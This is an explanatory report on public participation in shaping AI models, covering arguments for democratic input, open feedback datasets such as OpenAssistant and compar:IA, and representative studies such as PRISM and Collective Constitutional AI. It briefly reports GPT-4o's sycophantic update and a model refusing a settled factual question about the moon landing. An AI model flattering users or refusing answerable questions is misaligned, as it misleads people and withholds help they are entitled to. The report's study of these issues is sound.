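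Contribution is also a poor basis for giving people votes. If influence depended on it, heavy users and well-paid specialists would get the most, and a job applicant whom an AI system had turned down might get none. That would make representation worse. Seger and colleagues discuss ways of sharing profits that don't depend on who contributed, such as taxes or a "windfall clause". A company that adopts the clause promises to give away part of its profits in any year when they exceed a large share of the world's economic output, for instance 1%.

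### Accountability after release

Supporters of the accountability argument say outsiders can't properly check a model's values without seeing the judgements that shaped them, such as the user ratings that may have made GPT-4o sycophantic.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) connects accountability with the consent of the governed. Citizens must be able to object to what a government does, and to withdraw their consent, for as long as it holds power. Most research on democratic AI is about choosing a model's values during development, so the paper proposes a way for people to report bad experiences with a particular system after it is deployed. An organisation would look for patterns in the reports and act on them.

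Two American databases show why the patterns matter. The consumer finance regulator sends each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from analysing the complaints together. Health agencies, by contrast, check whether any vaccine side effects are reported unusually often. Researchers who analysed those reports helped establish that the heart inflammation linked to Covid-19 vaccines mainly affected younger men.

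Something similar may have happened with ChatGPT. Complaints about a sycophantic update spread on Twitter, where likes and reposts roughly showed how many people agreed, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Reddit users described severe mental-health crises involving "spiritual delusions", but Dai and colleagues found no comparable public response from the company. They suggest that Reddit's individual stories made it harder to see a pattern. They also admit that the delusions were probably a more complex problem, which OpenAI couldn't fix by restoring an earlier version.

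These examples also count against part of the accountability argument, because people found the problems without seeing any training data. Similarly, in 2020 and 2021 Mozilla collected reports through a browser extension and found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for videos that people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. So outsiders can often find a fault without the developer's data, but they may need that data to learn what caused it or to check that the developer has fixed it.

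Even then, the developer could protect private chats by giving auditors confidential access to the data instead of publishing it. Himmelreich would presumably prefer something like this, since he thinks wider participation largely duplicates existing governance and wants to make the administrative and executive side of government more democratic. Ovadya and colleagues agree that government action is crucial but doubt that it is enough, because companies know more about their models and can act faster, AI crosses borders, and some governments are not fully democratic themselves. On either view, the accountability argument supports a right to inspect and a right to complain and get an answer, but it doesn't by itself support a public vote.

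### Feedback as a public good

A public good is something people can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Published feedback data nearly fits this definition. Universities in Hanoi and Paris can train models on the same comparisons without using them up. Companies have little reason to pay for data they give away, so supporters want governments, charities or volunteers to provide it. The Public AI Network calls for public access, public accountability and permanent public goods. Siddarth proposes an "AI commons" of shared datasets, computing power and benchmarks, and public funding for open models in areas such as health and education.

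BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, is a precedent for building models this way. Over 1,000 volunteers built it in about a year with funding from the French government, according to Seger and colleagues. For a language with few speakers, even a small collection of feedback could be useful, for instance to check whether a judge model built elsewhere matches local preferences. A large developer may not think such a small market is worth the effort of collecting feedback.

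*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) calls democratic control of large language models illusory because building them takes so much technical work, organisation and energy. It compares such AI to nuclear power, which only powerful organisations can run. This is a good reason to doubt that open feedback alone will produce a public rival to ChatGPT. But it doesn't settle who should make the rules, since the operators of nuclear power stations don't write their own safety standards. *AI Narrative Breakdown* accepts that democratisation might work for small, specialised systems, which are the most likely to benefit from a modest public dataset.

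Leading developers could use open feedback too, and they have the computing power to get the most out of it. Their use wouldn't take the data away from anyone else, but taxpayers and volunteers would be subsidising the companies whose control they wanted to reduce. A licence fee would recover some of the money, as the contribution argument requires, but it would shut out researchers who can't pay unless the licence exempted them. Supporters of public feedback have to decide whether payment or openness matters more to them.

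### Participation without power

Each argument supports some kinds of participation much better than others:

| Argument | Supplying data | Advising on rules | Binding vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | No | Weakly | Yes, where people can't easily leave |
| Representation | Yes, from a representative sample | Yes | Not by itself |
| Contribution | Yes, on fair terms | Not by itself | Only through shared ownership |
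| Accountability | Yes, as reports of problems | Yes, if the developer has to answer | Not by itself |
| Public goods | Yes, as open data | On what to collect | No |

Of the ways the public can take part, supplying data requires a developer to give up the least power, and it gives the developer something valuable. A company can invite the public to rate answers and call this democratisation while still making every decision itself. Maas and Moreno Inglés report that Sloane and colleagues (2022) call such practices "participation-washing" and object to "exploitative and extractive forms of community involvement". Birhane and colleagues (2022) compare these practices to the way colonial rulers took over local systems of authority and made participation a tool of control. They warn that companies can use participants' contributions to build more profitable products with little benefit to the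 participants' communities.

These critics fear that public participation will make a company's power look publicly approved. Someone who has spent a weekend on a panel may find it harder to object to the result, and the company can cite the panel when others object. Maas and Moreno Inglés therefore argue that affected people need legal powers and perhaps a share in ownership. They also want people to be able to reject a system altogether, an option that participatory projects often leave out. Cooper and Zafiroglu add that discussing rules for a model's answers won't fundamentally change who holds power, and they urge companies to discuss what the models are for.

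Ovadya and colleagues hope their levels will expose organisations that claim to be more democratic than they are. They apply the levels to Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for a model. Anthropic removed duplicates, changed the wording slightly and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the principles in a model it released. The project reached level 1 at most, because Anthropic decided what to do with the public's principles. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set its criteria for changing or rejecting principles in advance, and level 3 if Anthropic had promised to adopt the result.

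Meta has tried two approaches, and neither gives a representative group of the public binding power. Its Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at level 4, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI, which are meant to be representative, only inform the company's decisions.

Ovadya and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta or at organisations that promote public deliberation, argue that companies have good reasons to hand over some decisions, since doing so may cost less than reacting to regulation, antitrust action or a loss of public trust. That is believable for disputes that executives would gladly let others settle, such as how a chatbot should discuss a sensitive cultural issue, but less so for decisions that directly affect revenue, such as when to release a model. A company can also break its promise to obey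 a panel when obeying becomes expensive, unless a contract or a law lets someone enforce it.

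## What feedback channels exist outside the developers, and what have they produced?

A public channel lets people outside AI developers and their data vendors contribute judgements to AI training. Since late 2022, volunteers, university researchers and the French government have built several. In some, contributors write answers or donate conversations. In others, they compare two answers or report a bad experience. All collect far less feedback than a large developer can collect from its own users, but some of the smaller ones have had the clearest effect on trained models.

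### OpenAssistant's volunteers

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets, started OpenAssistant shortly after ChatGPT's launch as an open alternative. The project's website gave volunteers short tasks. They could write a prompt, write the reply a good assistant would give, label a message for quality, or rank several replies to the same prompt.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf et al., 2023) describes a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers produced about 161,000 messages in 35 languages and about 461,000 quality ratings. LAION released the data under an open licence. Anyone could contribute, but about 89% of the contributors were men, and their median age was 26.

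The organisers trained both chat models and reward models on the data. Other researchers then used it to demonstrate QLoRA, a method for training large models on modest hardware. They took the reply that volunteers had ranked highest at each point in the conversations, which gave them about 9,200 examples, and trained a model called Guanaco to imitate them.

OpenAssistant stopped collecting data in 2023. Writing a good answer to a stranger's question takes effort, and contributing to later channels has taken much less.

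### Donated conversations

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, collected a dataset called WildChat by putting a free chatbot online that ran on OpenAI's models. In exchange for access, users agreed to let the institute record and publish their chats. The dataset contains more than a million conversations.

WildChat's users didn't rate anything, so the only feedback is what they wrote in the chats, such as complaints about a bad answer. WildBench, the test on which Liu and colleagues' models did worse after learning from complaints, takes its tasks from WildChat. The institute also included WildChat conversations in the training data for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024. Tülu 3 learned from them to imitate the answers of OpenAI's models, which is closer to distillation than to learning from people's judgements.

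Other projects let people donate chats they were having anyway. ShareGPT, a browser plugin for sharing ChatGPT conversations, collected over 400,000 of them. According to *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), about 90,000 became a public dataset before the service closed its programming interface. Vicuna, a well-known open model from 2023, learned from about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations, again mostly by imitating ChatGPT.

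ShareGPT's users had to click a button to share each chat. ShareLM, a Chrome plugin by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, saves chats automatically after users install it and accept its terms once. It covers ChatGPT and two kinds of chat page common for open models. A banner shows that it is recording and has a pause button.

The plugin keeps each conversation on the user's computer for 24 hours before uploading it, and until then the user can delete it or rate it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A program on the server then removes names, addresses and phone numbers, and the researchers check the data by hand before publishing it. Users can also give their age, country and gender, which would let researchers check whether groups X and Y prefer different answers to the career prompt.

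Ten people tried the plugin and rated it 4.7 out of 5 on average for first use. This suggests that it is easy to use, but doesn't show whether people will keep donating conversations. The ShareLM collection contains over 2.3 million conversations, but most come from older datasets that the researchers converted to a common format. WildChat and the commercial arena's data probably account for about two million. Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't say how many came through the plugin, but they do say that it doesn't have many users yet.

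### compar:IA, the French government's arena

A chatbot site that people want to visit can collect their judgements without a plugin. In October 2024 the French Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the state's digital directorate, opened compar:IA, an arena for the general public. It grew out of a search for French data that could be used to train language models without breaking copyright law. According to the project team's own paper, *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), French made up only 0.16% of the text used to train Meta's Llama 2.

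To enter the career prompt, a visitor ticks a box agreeing that others may reuse her data, but she doesn't create an account. Two unnamed models answer side by side, and she can continue the conversation with both. She can react to individual answers or vote on the whole conversation. The site then reveals which models they were and estimates how much energy they used. She isn't paid, but she gets free access to many models (104 by February 2026, 29 of them proprietary).

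By 7 February 2026, compar:IA had collected over 600,000 prompts. Termignon and colleagues also report more than 250,000 votes, but elsewhere in their paper that figure includes reactions to individual answers. The French Ministry of Culture's website showed 226,277 votes in June, towards a goal of 300,000. That month, the ministry's *Jeux de données compar:IA* listed separate datasets of about 149,000 votes and 93,000 reactions. The ministry has since merged its data into one dataset, which it says contains about 208,000 preferences. That is probably the best figure for how many judgements outsiders can use.

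If ChatGPT's users gave one rating for every 10,000 prompts, they would supply about as many judgements in a day as compar:IA's visitors did in its first 16 months.

The data is more impressive for how much of it is in French: about 89%, or roughly 358,000 entries. LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection in which researchers looked for users' complaints, is about 1.5% French, which would be about 15,000 conversations.

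Before publishing a conversation, the Compar:IA team has a language model check it for personal data. If the model finds any, the team drops the whole conversation, along with its votes and reactions, which removes about 5% of conversations. The team doesn't just black out names, because redaction might miss something or change the meaning. It keeps offensive content so that researchers can study it, according to Mozilla Data Collective's *Compar:IA conversations* (2026).

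#### Whose preferences it records

compar:IA makes it easy to take part by asking visitors nothing about themselves. As a result, nobody can tell how well they represent French speakers. If group X supplied 80% of the votes on career advice, researchers couldn't detect this or give group Y's votes more weight to make up for it.

Termignon and colleagues think visitors to compar:IA are more interested in AI than most people. Many also come through schools and universities. PIX, a national platform for learning digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI course, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026. Education and science make up about 32% of the topics in the prompts, while personal development and careers make up 4.5% and health 3.2%. People may avoid asking about confidential work or their health because the site may publish what they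 write.

Termignon and colleagues warn that visitors may favour answers that are longer, more confident or full of emojis, and that some may vote without reading both answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses the data to study how formatting, length and variety of vocabulary relate to votes. It found 137,293 French comparisons with a clear winner. In 19% of these, the user had chosen which two models to compare, and so presumably knew which models were competing but not which answer came from which.

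The compar:IA rankings may also have put open models at a disadvantage, because the platform at first ran them without the kind of hidden instructions that developers usually give proprietary models. This matters less for training, because a reward model learns which text people preferred, regardless of which model wrote it.

#### What people have done with the data

By February 2026, 778 people had requested access to the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. This count excludes people who got the data from the French government's own site, which doesn't require a request, and may include people who never used it.

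In October 2025 the team surveyed people who had requested access and got 25 responses, 68% from academics or other researchers and 20% from private companies. When asked about their main use of the data, 32% (about eight people) said model training, 24% research and 20% evaluation. The published results don't identify the models trained or show whether the training used the votes or only the prompts.

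Some other uses are public. In November 2025, the team and PEReN, a French government office that analyses digital platforms, used the Bradley–Terry formula to rank models from the votes and reactions. The start-up Bunka.ai studied over 175,000 conversations and found that people mainly wanted to learn something, get advice, create content or look up information. Neither project trained a model on the preferences.

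Licence terms also restrict developers who want to train on the preferences. The French state released the data under an open licence, but the terms for proprietary models and some open-weight models allow others to use their answers only for analysis and evaluation. A comparison that includes even one restricted answer therefore can't be used to train a reward model. If visitors were equally likely to see any pair of the 104 models, 75 of which aren't proprietary, about 52% of comparisons would include no proprietary model. Excluding the restricted open-weight models would lower the usable share further. A developer could keep the prompts and generate new answers with its own model, but nobody would have voted on those answers.

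No developer seems to have publicly named a model trained on compar:IA's preference data. But such a model may well exist, since Termignon and colleagues thank AI labs that reused the data without saying so publicly.

#### Expansion to other countries

The Digital Public Goods Alliance added compar:IA to its register of open technology that serves public purposes in November 2025. The compar:IA team began adapting the site to other languages that month and has chosen Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania for its first pilots. Denmark already has a version called AI-arenaen, with support from the country's digitisation agency, according to DataEthics.eu.

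The team wants tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each new language. In February 2026 the site had only 1,240 entries in Danish, though Danish was already its fourth most common language. Tens of thousands of votes would be plenty to check a judge model against Danish speakers' preferences. The participating countries have yet to decide how to govern the project together. For now, visitors in all of them can supply judgements but have no formal vote on which models to include or how to use the data.

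### HelpSteer3's paid professionals

A company can also publish human feedback that it has paid for. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, paid professional annotators to compare answers and released the results in HelpSteer3, under a licence that allows commercial use and training. HelpSteer3's preference dataset contains about 40,000 comparisons in 13 languages and covers general questions, science, programming and multilingual tasks, according to *mR3* (2025).

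That makes it about a fifth of the size of compar:IA's preference data, but it has a much clearer record of use in training. NVIDIA trained its own reward models on it, and *mR3* used it to train multilingual reward models that explain their reasoning before scoring an answer. *mR3* also used 140,000 votes released by the commercial arena. English accounted for 52% of those votes, followed by Polish, Russian and Chinese, at 5%. French therefore made up at most about 5%, or 7,000 votes, so compar:IA could have added a lot of French.

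HelpSteer3 is probably easier to use because NVIDIA designed it for training. The annotators all followed the same instructions, and developers don't have to work out which answers they may train on. But the public had no more influence on it than on any other paid dataset, because NVIDIA chose the prompts, the annotators and the instructions.

### Vincent's opt-in flywheel

The computer scientist Nick Vincent wants users of publicly minded AI services to build up a shared pool of data. His online book, *Data Flywheels and Public AI*, describes a public counterpart to companies' data flywheels, with software that lets users opt in to donating data for evaluating and training AI models meant to benefit the public.

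The first working version accompanies a website where people can chat with such models. It collects "notable chats", which can be good, bad or interesting. If a user asked the career question and got an answer that missed obvious signs of depression, she could donate that chat as a bad example without having to write a better answer or compare two alternatives. Vincent expects people to enjoy collecting good and bad chats, so they would benefit even before the pool was large enough to train a model.

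The donated chats are stored in a Git repository, which programmers use to track every change to their code. Contributors see a simpler page and don't need to know how Git works. Anyone with access to the repository can easily copy it and see what people added or removed and when. But Git also makes a chat harder to withdraw, because deleting it from the current version leaves it in the history unless someone rewrites that too. Copies on other people's computers also remain.

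compar:IA asks for consent before the first prompt, while ShareLM asks at installation and then records until the user stops it. With the flywheel's notable chats, users decide whether to donate a conversation after reading it. They know what they are giving away, but the pool will contain only chats that somebody thought worth the effort of donating.

If users are more likely to donate chats with bad answers, the donated chats can't be used to estimate how often a model fails, but they can be a very good source of difficult test questions. Suppose a model gives a bad answer in 5% of chats, and users donate one in ten of these but only one in 200 of the others. Out of 10,000 chats, they would donate 50 bad ones and about 48 others, so the model would seem to fail about half the time. But checking those 98 chats would turn up about as many failures as checking 1,000 random ones.

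Vincent thinks the donated chats can be used for evaluation now, but that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) needs more data. There is no known public count of the donated chats, or evidence that a developer has trained a model on them. The first version shows that someone can build such a channel, but it is unclear whether enough people will use it.

### Pooling complaints after release

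Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, a mechanism for pooling reports of bad experiences with an AI system. The organisation that runs the mechanism, its administrator, must analyse the reports together and be ready to act on them.

Dai and colleagues discuss an AI tool that writes notes during doctors' appointments. A hospital system acts as the administrator, and clinicians send it the original notes, their corrections and comments on the tool's mistakes. A clinician might dismiss a single error as bad luck, but 50 similar reports would be hard to ignore. If the reports showed that the tool often made errors with medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital could tell the tool's developer and warn its own staff.

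A developer that runs the mechanism itself knows when it changed its model and can fix the problem, but it may define the scope too narrowly or ignore what it finds. A charity or regulator that runs it has little information beyond the reports and can't change the model, but it can pressure the developer through the press or the courts.

Whoever runs a feedback channel also has to account for some people complaining more readily than others. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a bank's loan applicants but sends 30% of the reports of unfair treatment by its algorithm. Its members are reporting (0.3/0.1)/(0.7/0.9) ≈ 3.9 times as often per person as everyone else. If they are at most twice as likely as other people to report the same experience, that experience must be at least 1.9 times as common among them. Dai and colleagues describe an earlier method of theirs that uses such limits. The conclusion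 depends on the limit chosen. If the group might be four times as likely to report, the figures would no longer show that its members had more bad experiences.

Existing tools do parts of this job. Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so they can't give a detailed picture of one model. Bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults, usually deal with each fault separately. Votes in an arena can show that people prefer one model to another, but not what went wrong. Anthropic's Clio groups Claude conversations by topic, but it covers all kinds of chats, not just the ones users thought had gone badly.

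Social media posts are another substitute. Dai and colleagues report that posts on a ChatGPT forum about therapy, companionship and emotional support seem to have increased substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and that someone watching the forum could have noticed this almost immediately. But these posts can't show how common such use was or whether the new model caused the increase. Funny or shocking posts also get more attention on social media, so a dull fault that affects few people may never be noticed.

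As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public mechanism of this kind for AI systems in mainstream use. The closest successful example they give is FairFare, which collects data on ride-hailing drivers' earnings. The data helped drivers organise and directly affected legislation.

Even a successful mechanism wouldn't produce data that a developer could train on immediately. The reports would show that a model handles medication schedules badly, but someone would still have to write better answers, collect comparisons or build a test for this fault. The public would have helped decide what to fix, which most rating systems don't allow, but the developer would still choose how to fix it.

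### Which channels have changed a trained model?

| Channel and organiser | What contributors do | What they receive | What the organisers collected or released | Known effect on a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (LAION) | Write, label and rank messages | No pay | About 161,000 messages and 461,000 ratings, all released | Yes, including Guanaco |
| WildChat (Allen Institute for AI) | Chat and consent to publication | Free use of OpenAI's models | Over 1 million conversations | Yes, including Tülu 3, but mainly through OpenAI's answers |
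| ShareLM plugin (university researchers) | Donate and optionally rate chats | Control over what they share | A 2.3-million-chat collection, mostly from older datasets | None known from the plugin's own chats |
| compar:IA (French government) | Compare answers from two unnamed models | Free use of many models | About 208,000 preferences in the merged dataset | Survey respondents report training, but no known named model |
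| HelpSteer3 (NVIDIA) | Compare answers as paid work | Pay | About 40,000 comparisons | Yes, reward models from NVIDIA and *mR3* |
| Opt-in flywheel (Vincent) | Donate notable chats | A shared collection to explore | No known public count | None known |
| Aggregated individual reporting (various) | Report bad experiences | A chance that someone acts on them | No mainstream public version for AI | None known |

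OpenAssistant is the best example of unpaid members of the public changing a trained model through their judgements. HelpSteer3's comparisons also shaped models, but they came from paid professionals. WildChat and ShareGPT affected models too, but those models mostly learned to copy OpenAI's models. compar:IA has probably contributed to some training, but nobody can yet identify a specific change that French voters made to a model. Informal complaints helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but it did so by restoring an earlier version.

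The large developers could have trained on any of the published data without announcing it, so the list of affected models may be incomplete. The organisations behind OpenAssistant, WildChat and HelpSteer3 all trained models on their own data, while compar:IA and ShareLM mainly publish data for others. A public channel seems much more likely to have a visible effect if someone has committed to training a model on its data.

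## What happens when a sample of the public is asked?

Most public channels so far rely on whoever chooses to take part, which in OpenAssistant's case meant mainly young men. Researchers and developers can instead recruit people to match a population, as pollsters do. The results show how much people's preferences differ and what developers do with the public's answers.

### How much preferences differ

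PRISM is the best-known attempt to link ratings of AI answers to the people who gave them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour. They matched 300-person samples in the United States and the United Kingdom to each country's census by age, gender and ethnicity, and recruited the rest country by country so that no region would dominate. The participants were born in 75 countries, but they all spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

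Each participant filled in a survey and then held about six conversations with AI models: two on any topic, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". InstructGPT's raters had followed OpenAI's instructions, but PRISM's participants got no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They rated about 68,000 answers in 8,011 conversations.

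The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since random groups of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They let random groups from the American sample pick the model they rated highest on average, and checked how well it suited other people. Groups of ten were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that suited the population badly. All-male groups chose worse for the population than mixed groups did. Groups of 100 white people chose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups of the same size, but worse for people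 who weren't white.

No model was most people's first choice. The most popular one among Americans had a 45% chance of getting the highest rating when it appeared with three others chosen at random, well above the 25% expected if all the models had been equally popular.

The survey also asked participants to describe in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted all 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came first, with 49% of participants asking for it. Fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. Some requests conflicted directly:

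- About 15% of participants mentioned whether a model should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed feelings.
- About 11% mentioned guardrails, such as refusals and content limits. Of these, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often calling them censorship.
- About 18% didn't want a model to push its own opinions or be biased, but they disagreed about which way current models lean.

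Even people who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of the argument, and a few wanted unpopular claims they thought models were suppressing. Many people also attached conditions, such as that a model should sound human only if asked. A preference comparison can't record such conditions, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale doubt that a single reward model could capture such answers.

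But the 49% figure makes people look more divided than they are. The answers averaged 40 words, and people may not have mentioned things they take for granted. When the same participants used sliders to rate the importance of particular qualities, factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89 out of 100. Value alignment averaged 54, and its ratings varied widely. People seem to agree that a model should get its facts right and disagree about much of the rest. Sorting the answers also took some judgement. A second person independently sorted a tenth of them and agreed only moderately with the first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

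People don't always choose what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to generalise from, but they fit what happened with GPT-4o, where users seem to have rated flattering answers highly.

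### When the right answer isn't on offer

Raters can only choose between the answers they see. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One rater wants a reply that draws on her faith, and another wants a secular one. If the model produces four secular replies, the religious rater has to pick one of them, and the developer records a preference for secular comfort.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Meta employees, tested how often this is likely to happen. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts in a local language, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose between four answers to each: two that reflected opposite values,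 one balanced answer, and a Llama model's ordinary answer.

The study used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. Each choice scored 0 for the traditional or survival answer, 0.5 for the balanced answer and 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression answer, and a person's score was the average of their choices. Scores varied widely within all five countries.

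The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the scales. In English, the answers from all 21 fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people scored within the range the models covered. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional answers.

The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch. Someone with no strong values who chose at random would average about 0.5 on both scales, which is outside the models' corner. Each person also answered only about seven questions per scale, if the prompts were evenly divided, so individual scores are rough. The lack of variety in the models' answers is harder to dismiss. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer, and only 30% included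 one that reflected survival values.

An easy change to the prompt partly remedies this. When Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

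To test whether this affects training, the researchers had GPT-4o pick whichever answer to each PRISM prompt better fitted a particular value, such as tradition, and trained Llama models on its choices. When GPT-4o chose between PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the trained models fitted the value better than the untrained ones about as often as chance would predict. When it chose between the deliberately varied answers from one model, the trained models did so about 70–90% of the time. The experiment shows that varied answers make a preference easier to learn, but because GPT-4o also judged the results, it doesn't show that real people would be happier with the model.

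Meta used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons aren't in English, compared with 1% in PRISM. Raters explained their choices in 44% of all comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers.

Meta hired people through a data-labelling platform to make these comparisons, rather than using the 15,000 from the survey, and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. Only a subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Still, the dataset is about as large as compar:IA's collection of votes and includes the personal details that compar:IA chose not to ask for.

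### Anthropic lets the public write principles

PRISM and Community Alignment collected judgements without asking anyone to change a company's rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked people what the rules should be, although Anthropic kept the final say. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company and matched them to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company didn't track it. They also screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because such participants had caused problems in a pilot. This probably improved the suggestions, but it excluded people who may be affected by AI without following it.

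Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. They started with 21 examples from the researchers and had to vote on 30 statements, or on all that were available if there were fewer, before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that changing the AI's principles couldn't achieve, which left 275 statements. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, since the model had no means of doing so.

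To choose among the rest, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into groups by how they vote, in this case two groups. The measure multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement s:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

Suppose group X makes up 80% of participants and group Y 20%. If 90% of X and 40% of Y agree that career advice should be brisk, the statement has 80% support overall, but its score is the product of the two groups' support, 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A statement that 75% of each group supports scores 0.56 and ranks higher, although fewer people agree with it. The cut-off in the real exercise was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support. The researchers chose that cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

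*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, calls the exercise a step towards more democratic training but warns that it still involves a kind of majority rule. This is partly right. The measure stops a large group from imposing a principle that the smaller one rejects. But it doesn't help a minority too small to form its own group, and the smaller group can't get its own principles adopted if the larger one dislikes them. Because the process keeps only what nearly everyone accepts, it also gives little guidance on guardrails or seeming human, the questions that divided PRISM's participants.

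About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it shouldn't. Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The last two rows of the table give Elo scores, which measure how often raters preferred a model, relative to a version of Claude set at 0.

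| Test | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant, and it barely met the threshold. A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper labels this score harmlessness in its text but harmfulness in its table, so it isn't certain which model did better. The raters came from Surge AI, so a commercial vendor's workers judged the public's model too.

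The public's model showed less bias than the other model on all nine kinds of social stereotype in a standard test. It was also more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence could settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political opinion questions, however, its answers resembled those of Americans slightly less than the other model's did, by two to three points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model, which Americans had asked to be impartial, more often declined to give an opinion.

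These tests show that a developer can train a model on the public's principles without making it less capable, but Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model follows those principles. Participants also didn't say what should happen when two principles conflict, for example when the most helpful answer isn't the most impartial one, so the researchers left such conflicts to the model.

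### OpenAI tests its rules on the public

In February 2025, OpenAI announced a major update to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). The company said it wanted much broader public input and was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes an exercise of about that size. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and had to be able to read English. They didn't read the Model Spec. Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained the ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI had generated three of the four answers to cover different realistic opinions, much as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

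OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures how well a model's rankings under the Model Spec agreed with people's, not how much of the Model Spec people approve of. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, choosing at random would give 50%. The model had also been trained on human preference data, which may partly explain the agreement regardless of what the Model Spec says. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. The sample is also small outside the United States. Two thirds of the 1,000 participants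 were spread over 18 countries, an average of 37 per country, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points for each country on a yes-or-no question.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A researcher read the responses and drafted changes. Separately, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes, and tested which ones brought the rankings closer to the participants'. The automated method can handle far more responses, but it missed some of what people meant. For example, only the researcher saw that participants would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent in one conversation.

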